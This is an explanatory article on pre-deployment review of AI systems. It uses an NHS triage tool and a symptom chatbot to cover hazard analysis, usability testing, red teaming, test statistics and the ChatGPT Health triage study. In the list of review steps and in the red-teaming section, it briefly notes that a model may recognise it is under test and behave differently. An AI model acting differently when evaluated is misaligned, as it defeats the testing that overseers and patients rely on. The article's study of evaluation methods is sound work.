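# Pre-deployment review of AI systems: safety checks, use scenarios and usability testing

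## What a release review covers

A pre-deployment review, or release review, is an examination of an AI system before people begin to rely on it. The organisation responsible gathers evidence about how the system behaves and how well people can use it, then decides whether to release, restrict, delay or reject it.

In July 2026, for example, the National Health Service (NHS) in England announced an AI triage tool for the NHS App, its app for patients. Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and from whom. The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users of the app by April 2028 (NHS England, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*). The patient describes a problem, and the tool asks follow-up questions based on the answers, sometimes requests photos, and writes a summary for the clinician (HTN, *NHS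 App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*, 2026). It then directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice (pharmaphorum, *AI-powered triage is coming to the NHS App*).

Reviewers check whether such a tool is safe in the uses for which the health service offers it. For example, it should not send someone having a heart attack to a pharmacy. They also check whether patients can use it, including those who see poorly or read little English, and whether it will be running at eight in the morning, when many patients try to get same-day appointments.

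The one trial result that the government has publicised answers none of these questions. Phone queues fell by 29% at a GP practice in Sussex, but The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026) noted in July that nobody had independently published the figure. Queues would shorten if patients were reaching the right service without phoning, but also if some gave up or went to a pharmacist with something that needed a doctor.

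### Model, system and use

A model is the trained network. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls it a "mathematical construct" that produces an inference or prediction from new data. FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), uses a separate term for the whole device. The system is the model plus its interface, instructions, tools, data and operating procedures, and patients always use the model as part of that system. For the triage tool, the system would include the question screens, the photo upload, the directory of local services, the summary that the clinician reads and whatever happens when the tool cannot handle a case.

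The intended use is the purpose, users and setting for which the maker offers the system. The EU's AI Act calls this the "intended purpose". In the Act's May 2026 wording, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, promotional material and sales statements help define it, along with the instructions and technical documentation. A maker that describes its system as general guidance in the manual but advertises it as giving a diagnosis has therefore widened the system's intended purpose.

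A use scenario describes one user doing one task with the system in one setting. Suppose the maker offers the tool only for the account holder's own symptoms. A man who logs in at lunchtime about his sore knee is within the intended use. A father who logs in at two in the morning and describes his feverish toddler is outside it, but his use is easy to predict. This is foreseeable misuse, which is use outside the intended purpose that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. The Act's definition also covers misuse that arises from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Device makers have a further category, "abnormal use", for sabotage and recklessness that no reasonable interface design could control. IEC's *Medical devices* (2015), the international standard IEC 62366-1, adds that abnormal use does not excuse the manufacturer from considering protections outside the interface.

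A use error is an action or omission by a user that leads to a result the maker did not intend and the user did not want. For example, a patient makes a use error if he answers "no" to a question about radiating pain because he does not know what "radiating" means. The usability standard ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), uses this term instead of "user error" because the older phrase blames the user. It also notes that users may not know that an error has occurred. This is a problem in triage because the patient who misunderstood the question gets a recommendation that looks normal. The standard does not count system malfunctions as use errors. The two are hard to separate in a conversational system because the quality of the answer depends on how the patient phrased the question, so a reviewer may reasonably record one bad outcome as both.

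FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) defines a critical task as one that would or could cause serious harm if a user did it incorrectly or not at all, and it counts compromised medical care as harm. For example, reporting chest pain is a critical task. Changing the text size usually isn't, but it becomes one for a patient who can't otherwise read the advice to call an ambulance.

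### Usability and availability

ISO defines usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is how accurately and completely they reach the goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort, money and other resources they use relative to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, mental and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations. The context includes the users, their goals and tasks, their resources, and their social and technical surroundings.

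A system can do well on one of the three components and badly on another. A triage tool could be quick and pleasant to use and still send people to the wrong place, so high patient satisfaction would not show that it works. ISO also states that usability is an outcome of use and "not an attribute of a product". A claim that a chatbot is usable therefore needs to specify who uses it, for what and where. A good result with young office workers does not establish that housebound patients in their eighties can use it. The scope for medical devices is narrower than ISO's. The FDA guidance focuses primarily on whether people can use a device safely and effectively, and IEC 62366-1 covers usability only where it bears on safety.

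Availability is the share of time in which the system works if someone tries to use it. A service that is up for 99% of a 30-day month is down for 7.2 hours. Those hours might affect few people if they are spread over quiet nights, but they could cover most of the time the NHS wants the tool for if they fall on weekday mornings. A release review therefore needs to state when the failures happen and what patients can do in the meantime, as well as the average.

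### Verification and validation

Every review checks whether the makers built the system to its specification (verification) and whether the system, as built, suits its users and its purpose (validation). *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices*, a set of FDA webinar slides by Hoste, Feng and Wiyor, takes both terms from the US quality rule for medical devices. Under that rule, verification compares the design's output with its input requirements, while validation compares the device with user needs and intended uses. The rule also called for validation on production units under actual or simulated conditions of use. In February 2026 the FDA replaced most of the rule's text with a reference to the international standard ISO 13485, whose requirements it had judged substantially similar.

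Suppose the triage tool's specification requires it to send anyone who reports crushing chest pain to emergency care. Testers type "crushing chest pain", the tool responds correctly, and verification is complete. Then a patient types that he has pulled something in his chest carrying the shopping and feels a bit sick. If the tool suggests a pharmacy, it has failed him while still meeting its specification. More verification would not have found this fault, because it is in the specification itself.

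The word "validation" can have different meanings in a supplier's documents. According to the FDA draft, AI developers often use it for the tuning of a model during training, and the agency asks manufacturers to avoid that sense in their submissions. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes tuning in its use of the term. Its "validation data" are used to evaluate and tune a trained system, while its "testing data" are used for the independent evaluation before the system reaches the market. A buyer who reads that a supplier has validated its model should ask whether this means tuning or independent evaluation.

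### The usual order of steps

No single standard sets out the whole sequence for AI systems. IEC 62366-1 covers the stretch from describing the users to the final usability test, and developers' own guidance contributes steps such as red teaming and staged rollout. Put together, the order is roughly this:

1. Analysis on paper: the team lists use scenarios and what could go wrong in each, which gives the later tests their targets.
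2. Scenario tests and red teaming: testers run the scenarios and deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm, which exposes many faults before any user meets them.
3. Deployment simulation: the team replays the opening part of past real conversations and lets the new model write the next reply, which adds the way people actually write and makes evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is under test) less likely.
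4. Formative tests: a few users try an unfinished design, which reveals misunderstandings while they are still cheap to fix.
5. Human factors validation test, also called a summative test: representative users attempt the critical tasks with the finished design, which adds evidence that they can do so safely.
6. Controlled experiment: researchers compare people who have the system with people who do not, which shows whether it improves on what they would otherwise have done.
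7. Availability tests: engineers overload the system and break parts of it, which shows whether it will keep running and what users see when it stops.
8. Silent trial: the system runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from those who decide, which adds the real mix of cases without letting the output influence anyone's care.
9. Staged release: growing groups receive the system, with a check before each step, which brings out rarer problems while limiting the number of people exposed.

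A review starts with the methods that use few resources and harm no one. These cannot replace the later methods because, according to the FDA guidance, reviewers cannot anticipate many use errors until they simulate and observe the use of a device. The guidance also treats the probability of a use error as very difficult to determine, so it gives more weight to the severity of the potential harm. In practice, the team may have to return to earlier steps, because a change made after the fifth step can undo what the second one established.

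The NHS timetable looks like a staged release, going from one practice in Sussex to 200,000 patients in London and then the whole country. Whether it works as one depends on what would make the NHS stop between stages.

### Who carries out the review

Four parties share the work. A model developer trains the model, a product builder turns it into a system for some purpose, an adopter such as a hospital or public agency makes that system available to people, and a regulator examines the evidence for some kinds of product. The AI Act defines these roles a little differently. A "provider" develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name; a "downstream provider" builds a model into a system; a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that commissions a chatbot and launches it under its own name would also count as a provider.

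*PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from the Partnership on AI, a group of companies, academics and civil society organizations, recommends that model developers test against intended uses and foreseeable unintended ones before release. It asks them to document the results and the model's limits for downstream builders, who, it says, still need to evaluate the risks of their own use cases. A company that makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has both jobs. OpenAI failed at them in 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that had passed review and withdrew it within days.

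An organisation that adopts an AI system is in a weaker position than the one that built it. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* tells organisations to define acceptance criteria that reflect their own use and risks, request test methods and results from suppliers, and check these against the criteria. A named accountable person should then authorise the deployment and record the reasons. This advice is sensible, but it depends on suppliers being willing to share their test methods and results.

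NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two standards that divide responsibility for clinical risk in English health care. The manufacturer manages risk from design to delivery under DCB0129, and the organisation that deploys the product manages it in use under DCB0160. The deploying organisation may demand the manufacturer's safety case report, which lists the risks found, the controls built in and the controls left to the deploying organisation. According to the NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971*, that organisation must still assess how its own staff and patients will use the system and what local risks arise.

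Regulators mostly judge evidence that others produce. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the intended users and their training, the setting, the clinical workflow, and how much the device automates compared with current care. In May 2026 the agency also issued final guidance on the usability evidence to include in an application (Federal Register, 2026). Which of these duties are legally binding varies by country and product.

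### Why a review of the model is not enough

Sharing the work this way tempts everyone downstream to rely on the developer's results. There are good reasons to do so. The developer knows the model best, and few hospitals, for example, could test whether a model would help someone make weapons. Thousands of products may also use the same model, and repeating all the tests for each one would be wasteful.

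But the risk of a system depends on things that the model's developer cannot see. The Australian Government guidance compares a chatbot that answers simple questions in office hours, with staff watching, with the same chatbot answering harder questions around the clock and unsupervised. The risk differs even though the model is the same. In the triage tool, a flawless model could still do harm if the list of pharmacies is out of date, a photo fails to upload, or the clinician's screen cuts off a summary after three lines. Other parts of the system can also reduce risk. For example, a fixed rule that sends every mention of chest pain to emergency care can make up for a model that sometimes misjudges it. A model's test score may therefore make the finished system look better or worse than it is, and a buyer cannot tell which from the score alone.

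A release review also covers how people use the system. Flashman's (2026) article for the organisation Patient Safety Learning is titled *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*. If that is right, a test in which experts type complete, well-ordered case descriptions leaves out the part most likely to go wrong.

### Where the methods come from

Most of these methods predate chatbots. The analysis on paper borrows from safety engineering. The FDA guidance recommends failure mode effects analysis and fault tree analysis, which military and aerospace engineers developed in the mid-twentieth century. ISO published its first definition of usability in this series in 1998. The FDA issued guidance on use errors with medical devices in 2000, the first edition of IEC 62366 followed in 2007, and the two English standards date from 2009. AI developers later adopted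 parts of this work, such as the attention to foreseeable misuse, and added red teaming, which came from military and computer-security practice. The older fields have changed more slowly. In August 2026, the FDA revised its human factors guidance for the first time in ten years. It updated the definitions but kept its basic expectations, according to *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the consultancy Emergo by UL. In England, NHS England held eleven focus groups on its two standards in 2025. All eleven wanted to keep the standards mandatory and named AI governance among the things missing.

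## Listing use scenarios and what can go wrong in them

Makers of medical devices call the first step of a release review, the analysis on paper, a use-related risk analysis. FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), a draft guidance mainly for medicines that come with a device such as an injector, sets out the steps. They need little change for a chatbot. (Some laws also require an impact assessment, which covers part of the same ground.)

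### From users to tests

The team first describes the users and where they will use the system. The FDA's 2016 human factors guidance lists relevant personal characteristics, including eyesight, memory, literacy, emotional state and the user's illness. The last two are especially important for a chatbot that gives advice on symptoms, because someone who is frightened or in pain may type little and read carelessly.

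The next step is a task analysis, which breaks the use of the system into single actions. In the FDA's example, the user of a home blood glucose meter inserts a test strip, pricks a finger, applies the blood, waits, reads the number, interprets it and decides what to do. An observer can see most of these actions, but not the interpreting. The draft guidance calls tasks that depend on understanding the product's information "knowledge tasks" and notes that testers generally have to check them by asking questions. Most of the important tasks with a chatbot are similar. The user has to decide which symptoms to mention, understand the questions and grasp how urgent the advice is.

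For each action, the team asks how the user or the system could fail. The simplest use error is skipping the action. The team can find others by asking what the user might fail to notice, misread or do wrongly, and by reading complaints about similar products. The FDA's draft on AI-enabled devices repeats an older instruction to look for hazards both when the device works normally and when something has broken. It adds that missing or unclear information is a risk. For example, users may not realise that a device performs worse on some subtypes of a disease.

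The team then rates how severe the harm would be and marks the critical tasks. For medicines combined with a device, the FDA counts a task as critical if it could cause any harm, not only serious harm. The draft also tells makers to consider what happens if the same error recurs. For example, a chatbot that tells a tired woman to rest once probably does her no harm, but if she gives the same incomplete answers every month and gets the same advice, her cancer may be diagnosed a year late.

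The next step is to choose a safeguard. The FDA prefers design changes, then protective measures such as alerts, and last, warnings and training, because people forget their training and may not have the instructions at hand. Suppose the chatbot is meant only for adults, but a parent might ask it about a child. A line in the terms of use is the weakest safeguard. A warning triggered by the word "toddler" is better, and a first screen that gives no advice until the user enters the patient's age is better still.

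Finally, the team names the test that will check the safeguard. In the draft's example, the user of an injector has to hold a button for ten seconds. Letting go early delivers only a partial dose, so the task is critical. The safeguard is an instruction to hold the button until it clicks, and the test is a numbered task in the final usability study. The FDA also uses the analysis when deciding whether the maker must submit that study.

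The table below applies these steps to an imaginary symptom-advice chatbot for adults.

| Use scenario | What could go wrong | Worst likely harm | Critical task? | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man reports nausea and tiredness but not his tight chest, which he puts down to lifting boxes | The chatbot does not ask about his chest and advises rest | Death from an untreated heart attack | Yes: reporting all the symptoms | The chatbot asks about chest discomfort in everyday words before it gives advice | Usability test in which people act out an illness described to them in lay terms |
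| A father describes his feverish toddler from his own account | The chatbot assumes an adult patient | Late treatment of a serious infection | Yes: saying who is ill | No advice until the user enters the patient's age; a separate route for children | Scenario tests with children's cases in which the user first gives no age |
| A woman writes that she has "a migraine", though the pain came on within seconds | The chatbot accepts her label and suggests painkillers | Death or disability from a bleed in the brain | Yes: describing how the pain began | A question about how it started, and a fixed rule that sends sudden severe headache to emergency care | Scenario tests in which users give emergencies harmless names |
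| A lonely man wants to talk at night and says he has a headache | The chatbot keeps asking about the headache and misses hints of suicide | Death by suicide | Yes: reaching a person who can help | The chatbot asks directly about suicidal thoughts and offers a one-tap call to a crisis line | Red teaming with long conversations in which the hints come late |
| A user wants to keep the advice on a sprained ankle but cannot find the save button | She has to start again | Annoyance and lost time | No | A save button beneath the advice | Formative test |

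In the first row, one safeguard deals with both the man's use error and the chatbot's failure to ask. The fourth row differs because the man did not come for triage. A team that took its scenarios only from the product description would have missed this scenario.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Several methods can produce a table like this. The most common in medicine is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which 48 of the 62 studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used. The team maps the process and asks how each step could fail and what would follow. For the chatbot, the steps would include uploading a photo, looking up the nearest pharmacy and sending a summary to the clinician. The FDA guidance recommends a mixed team, for example a patient or clinician who has used such a device, a design engineer and a human factors specialist.

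The team usually scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the scores to get a "risk priority number". Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, explain why the multiplication is unsound. The scores are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. Very different risks can also get the same number. A mild failure that happens often (severity 3, occurrence 8, detection 8) scores 192, and so does a severe one that happens rarely (8, 3, 8). Adding one point to the severity of each raises the mild failure to 256 but the severe one to only 216.

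The same researchers advised against using these numbers to set priorities, but in *Failure mode and effects analysis: too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) they saw value in having a team map the process together. A reviewer can keep the map and sort the failures by severity alone instead of multiplying scores.

FMEA works well for faults that begin in one part, such as a photo that fails to upload. It is less effective at finding harms that result from several causes combined. For those, teams can use fault tree analysis, in which they start from a harm, such as a missed heart attack, and work back to the combinations of events that could produce it.

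### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed, is meant for cases where people come to harm even though nothing breaks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) summarises the reasoning behind it, which is that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems come from unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

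The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as the death of a patient with a treatable illness. They then name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. Here the hazard is that a patient does not know they are having an emergency. Next, the analysts draw a diagram showing which people and components control others, and what information they get back. The chatbot influences what the patient does, the patient decides what to tell the chatbot, and the clinician can overrule the chatbot's advice after reading its summary.

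The analysts then take each control action and ask how it could be unsafe. The method has four standard possibilities, which look like this for the action "advise emergency care":

- The chatbot does not give the advice when the patient needs it.
- It gives the advice when there is no emergency, and the patient learns to ignore it.
- It gives the advice too late, after fifteen questions about other things.
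- It withdraws the advice too soon, because the patient replies that he feels a bit better.

Each unsafe action leads to a design constraint, such as asking about emergencies first. The diagram can also show where feedback is missing. If the chatbot tells a patient to call an ambulance and he closes the app, nobody knows whether he called. The clinician's summary may also omit that the patient skipped two questions. A team using FMEA could easily overlook both problems, since every part worked as designed.

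The method takes time because even a small system has many control actions, and the team has to consider each of them in four ways. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) therefore recommends that AI companies without a structured method begin with a pilot, in which one or two people analyse a single threat and compare the hazards they find with those the company already knows about.

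### The automated-driving approach

Automated cars face an endless variety of roads, weather and other drivers, so their makers first state an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions the system is built for. A car's domain might be motorways in daylight without snow. The chatbot's could be adults in England who write in English about their own new symptoms.

The statement is useful only if the system can detect when it has left the domain. A car can detect nightfall, and its map shows when it is leaving the motorway. The chatbot cannot detect that a user is asking on behalf of a two-year-old, so it has to ask, and people sometimes answer wrongly.

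ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. It also covers foreseeable misuse. The standard divides scenarios by whether the makers know about them and whether they are hazardous. An adult asking the chatbot about a sore knee is a known safe scenario if tests show that it handles the case well. If tests show that it misses a stroke when the user misspells "slurred", that scenario is known and unsafe, and the makers can fix the fault or exclude the scenario from the domain.

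Unknown unsafe scenarios are difficult because nobody can put them in the table. For example, users might paste in old hospital letters, and the chatbot might treat last year's symptoms as current. Once somebody thinks of this scenario or sees it happen, it becomes known. Under the standard, makers search for such scenarios until they have good grounds to believe that the remaining risk is acceptably low. In practice, this requires analysis and many miles of driving and simulation. For an AI product, this approach makes unknown scenarios an explicit subject of the review, which neither FMEA nor STPA does by itself.

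### How complete the lists are

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested whether two competent teams would produce much the same list, as they would if these methods worked as well as their structure suggests. They ran two workshops on one day at a London service where pharmacists manage patients on the blood thinner warfarin. The workshops had the same facilitators and task analysis, and each had five participants, matched by profession. One group used a health-care version of FMEA and found 72 risks in six hours. The other used the structured what-if technique, a quicker brainstorming method, and found 61 in two hours.

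Only 17 of those 61 risks had a full match on the FMEA list, and another 11 had a partial match. The FMEA group gave 12 of its risks the highest rating and marked them for further analysis, but none of those 12 had a full match on the other list.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch, releasing it, and checking what share of the next catch is marked. If partial matches count as half, the two lists had about 23 risks in common. The total is then about 61 × 72 ÷ 23, or roughly 190, of which the two groups together had found about 110. This assumes that all risks are equally easy to find, but obvious risks tend to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither, which would make the true total higher.

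Some of the gaps arose because the task analysis covered only the service itself, and both groups largely kept to that scope. Earlier investigations had already found serious problems in communication between the service and GPs. The FMEA group did ask whether patients understood their treatment, but set the question aside because it did not fit the format. A team reviewing a triage chatbot could make the same mistake if it ends its analysis when the advice appears on the screen and does not consider what happens if the patient then finds the pharmacy closed.

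Shebl and colleagues had similar results at two English hospitals, where separate teams analysed the use of two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 failures, and only 17 were on both lists. In three years of incident reports, the researchers found 22 relevant incidents, 13 of which were of types that the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that the local FMEA at a British radiotherapy centre had not anticipated 13 of 38 incidents.

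These hospital teams therefore foresaw roughly 60 to 65% of the incidents. That is useful, but the figure may overstate how well the method works, because staff report only some incidents, and subtle problems are easy to miss both when listing what could go wrong and when reporting what did. The samples are also small, and all three studies come from health care. Still, the participants were analysing established processes that they knew well. A team analysing a new AI product has less experience to draw on, so there is little reason to expect its list to be more complete.

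### Language models as hazard analysts

A language model can list a hundred hazards in a minute, so it could help fill gaps in a hazard list. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. In the studies that relied mainly on prompting, the models quickly produced useful drafts, but they also missed rare hazards, repeated themselves, offered generic entries and suggested weak safeguards. Many studies used public examples, which the models may have seen in training, so the results could look better than they would on a new product.

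*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,000 cases from car makers' own safety work instead of public examples. All of them concern one malfunction, in which the car drives forward or applies torque when it should not. The researchers gave nine models the details of a situation, such as the road, the weather and the speeds, and asked them to describe the hazard and rate the risk. The rating covers severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid harm), and a fixed table in the car-safety standard ISO 26262 combines these into an overall level.

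The models almost always correctly identified who was at risk, but they were much worse at explaining how the harm would happen. The best score for agreement with the experts' causal chain was 0.20 out of 1. For the overall risk level, the best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights each level equally. The models often left out details that made the situation dangerous.

When the models were asked to write out their reasoning first, the share of cases that needed special safety measures but were rated as needing none rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. The equivalent of this serious error in a release review would be marking a critical task as non-critical, and the task might then never be properly tested. Stronger models have appeared since, and results for one type of car malfunction are weak evidence about chatbots. But for now, this is a good reason to let a model propose entries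 and leave the ratings to people.

Better models seem to find more. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that guides language models through STPA, then had the models analyse the tool itself. A stronger pair of models arrived at 18 of the researchers' 21 principles for a sound analysis and all 8 of their principles for running such a tool, while a weaker pair arrived at 12 and 3. For every control action, the tool also creates a blank entry for each of the four ways the action could be unsafe, so the model cannot skip one. But the model can still leave a whole controller out of the diagram, in which case the tool creates no entries for that controller's actions.

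People may agree with each other more when they check a list than when they write one. Two engineers reviewed each case in *SAFARI* and agreed on about 90% of the entries, far more than the hospital teams did when they wrote their own lists. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but checking a model's draft may be a better use of an expert's time than writing a list from scratch. The expert would still have to look for what the draft left out.

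### When the list of uses has no end

All these methods rely on the team being able to say what the system is for. A glucose meter has seven tasks, while a general-purpose assistant has as many as its users can think of, from recipes to tenancy disputes. Its makers may overlook even a common use, as OpenAI did with personal advice. This leads to the objection that a risk table for such a product covers an arbitrary sample of its uses and gives those who approve it a false sense of security.

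One reply is that the list can grow. The FDA expects makers to include foreseeable misuse from the start and to update the analysis when new risks emerge after release. A radiotherapy team did this by linking its FMEA to the form on which staff reported incidents. In just over 15 months, the reports revealed 16 failure modes that the analysts had missed, according to *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*. Developers of popular assistants have far more data, and they can group past conversations by topic and add a scenario for any topic that is common or could lead to grave harm.

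However, usage data only describe what people did with the last version, and a new feature such as voice or memory may attract uses that the data don't include. A dangerous use can also be too rare to form a group of its own. Reviewers also can't tell from the data when the list is long enough. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) note in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that no widely accepted standard exists for deciding when a set of tests for an AI agent is adequate, and that developers rely on their own judgement for each project.

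Starting from the harms, as STPA does, also helps because there are fewer harms than uses. A user might mention chest pain while asking for a training plan, a diet or help with an email to his boss. The team can require the assistant to respond to chest pain in any of these conversations without having to foresee all three. This approach works less well for harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on the assistant for company, where no single message is alarming.

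The objection is therefore correct that the list cannot be complete, but even the warfarin service, with only seven steps on its map, could not claim to have listed everything. Unlike the maker of a narrow product, the maker of a general assistant mostly cannot refuse uses it has not analysed, so it has to put more effort into tests that do not depend on the list, such as open-ended red teaming and replaying real conversations.

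## Scenario tests and red teaming of the system without users

The last column of the risk table lists a test for each row, and several of those tests need no users. A tester or a script sends the system a message and checks the reply. These tests need few resources, so a team can run thousands of them and repeat them whenever the model, the instructions or the data change.

### From scenario to test case

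A test case has an input, an expected behaviour and a rule for scoring the reply. For the father with the feverish toddler, the input might be "really hot since last night and won't drink, what do I do", with no mention of age. The chatbot should ask how old the patient is before giving any advice. It fails if it recommends paracetamol and rest, even though that might be good advice for an adult. The team would also write versions with spelling mistakes, and longer ones in which the father mentions the age only in his third message.

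Someone has to decide what the right behaviour is, and experts may disagree. The FDA draft on AI-enabled devices calls the best available answer the "reference standard" and recommends that experts label each case without knowing each other's decisions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested the health section of OpenAI's chatbot. Three doctors separately rated the urgency of each written case, and the researchers accepted either of two neighbouring levels when both were reasonable.

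The team also chooses how many cases of each kind to include. According to Ramaswamy and colleagues, 262 doctors listed types of situation for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health tests, and OpenAI turned these into 5,000 synthetic conversations. For medical devices, the FDA asks in its draft for test data from different sites than the development data, because a model can learn patterns specific to one hospital. A chatbot team can apply the same principle by keeping some test cases hidden from the people who write the chatbot's instructions.

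Each case needs more than one run, because a language model can answer the same message differently each time. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the same asthma emergency 25 times and asked for a letter from A to D. It chose emergency care four times, so a team that had run the case once might have recorded a pass.

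A script can score an answer given as a single letter, but a free-text answer needs a human or a model as grader. Doctors are slow and expensive, so many teams have a model do most of the grading and ask people to check a sample. The two models that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used as graders disagreed on 11.5% of one set of free-text answers, so the choice of grader can affect whether a system passes. The tested system's own confidence is a poor substitute for a grader. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested 15 chatbots on 112 written cases. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underestimated an emergency.

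Finally, the team sets a pass mark before it sees any results, so that it isn't tempted to lower the mark to fit the score. The FDA draft also warns against adjusting the model based on the test results. A team that fixes the failures and reruns the same cases will get a better score, but part of the improvement may apply only to those cases, so the team needs to test on new ones.

### Ordinary use and red teaming

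Tests of ordinary use check whether the system does its job when people use it roughly as expected. They should include harmless requests that sound alarming, since a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would pass every test involving a real emergency. In red teaming, testers try to make the system behave as badly as they can. They might spend an hour on a single conversation, such as the lonely man's in the risk table, changing their approach each time the system responds well.

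Red teaming finds faults that nobody listed in advance, but it does not show how often they occur. A dangerous reply that takes an expert an afternoon to find might come up by accident every day in ordinary use, or it might never come up.

Tests of ordinary use give a failure rate for the chosen cases, which may differ from the rate in real use. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of emergencies and 1% of other cases. If half the test cases are emergencies, it fails 5.5% of the test cases. If emergencies make up 1% of real use, it fails about 1.1% of the time. A team that knows the real mix can correct for this, but not for test messages being tidier than what people type. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

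### What a clean result allows

Suppose the chatbot passes every run. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* for large *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 1,000 clean runs, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day at a million uses a day. The team would need three million clean runs to bring that bound down to one failure a day. Few teams could have people check that many replies, which is one reason to prefer safeguards that do not depend on the model, such as a fixed rule for chest pain.

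The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and it recommended emergency care in all 128 answers. For 128 independent runs, the bound would be 2.3%. But the answers came from only eight texts, two for each illness, with small changes to details such as the patient's race. One of the journal's reviewers objected that if such changes made no difference to the output, the system was not being tested hundreds of times. If only the eight texts count as independent, the bound is about 31% (the 3/*n* shortcut is too inaccurate for so few runs).

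The same uncertainty applies when a system fails some of its tests. If the pass mark is 95% and a chatbot gets 96 of 100 cases right, the 95% confidence interval reaches down to about 90%, so a system that is worse than the pass mark could easily have got this score by luck. With 960 right out of 1,000, the lower limit is still only 94.6%, and it takes about 2,000 cases at the same success rate to lift it above 95%. This is why the FDA draft suggests comparing the confidence limit with the pass mark and says that relying on the average alone is generally not acceptable in the main analysis. For repeated measurements on one patient, it asks for methods that account for the overlap, since the interval would otherwise be too narrow.

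A larger sample does not help if it lacks the hard cases. The FDA draft gives the example of two devices, A and B, that detect a skin disease from phone photos. They use the same diagnostic model, but A has a stricter filter for poor-quality images. A may score better because some of the images it rejects are good photos of difficult cases.

Suppose that both devices receive 1,000 photos and the shared model would classify 850 correctly. B accepts them all and scores 85%. A rejects 200, including 100 that the model would have classified correctly, so it scores 750 out of 800, or 94%. A's patients are no better off, and 200 of them get no result. The draft recommends reporting the share of rejected images and recalculating the score with all of them counted as errors, which would give A 75%. A chatbot's score can rise in the same way if testers leave out conversations in which it refused to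 answer or the grader could not classify the reply.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and Ramaswamy and colleagues began testing it two days later. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. They then made 16 variants of each of the 60 texts by changing the patient's race, the patient's gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether family or friends played down the symptoms. This gave 960 answers.

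Every prompt instructed the chatbot to use only the information in the message and choose one letter. A meant monitoring at home, B seeing a doctor within weeks, C seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D going to the emergency department now. The chatbot had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question.

In the cases with a single right answer, the chatbot did best on the middle levels, with 93% of the B cases and 77% of the C cases correct. It chose too urgent a level in 65% of the answers about patients who could stay at home. For emergencies, it chose C instead of D in 33 of 64 answers (51.6%), according to the study's supplementary tables. Those answers covered only two illnesses. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. The 51.6% figure excludes twelve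 other scenarios, including appendicitis and internal bleeding, because the doctors had accepted either C or D for them.

The journal's reviewers raised the main objections before publication. One said that patients would not write prompts like those in the study, suspected that open-ended answers might differ from fixed-format ones, and questioned the small number of emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that a fixed format made the scoring reproducible, and acknowledged that they had not tried other wordings. They also argued that the chatbot was unlikely to do better with real users, because the study's texts were complete and well organised. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

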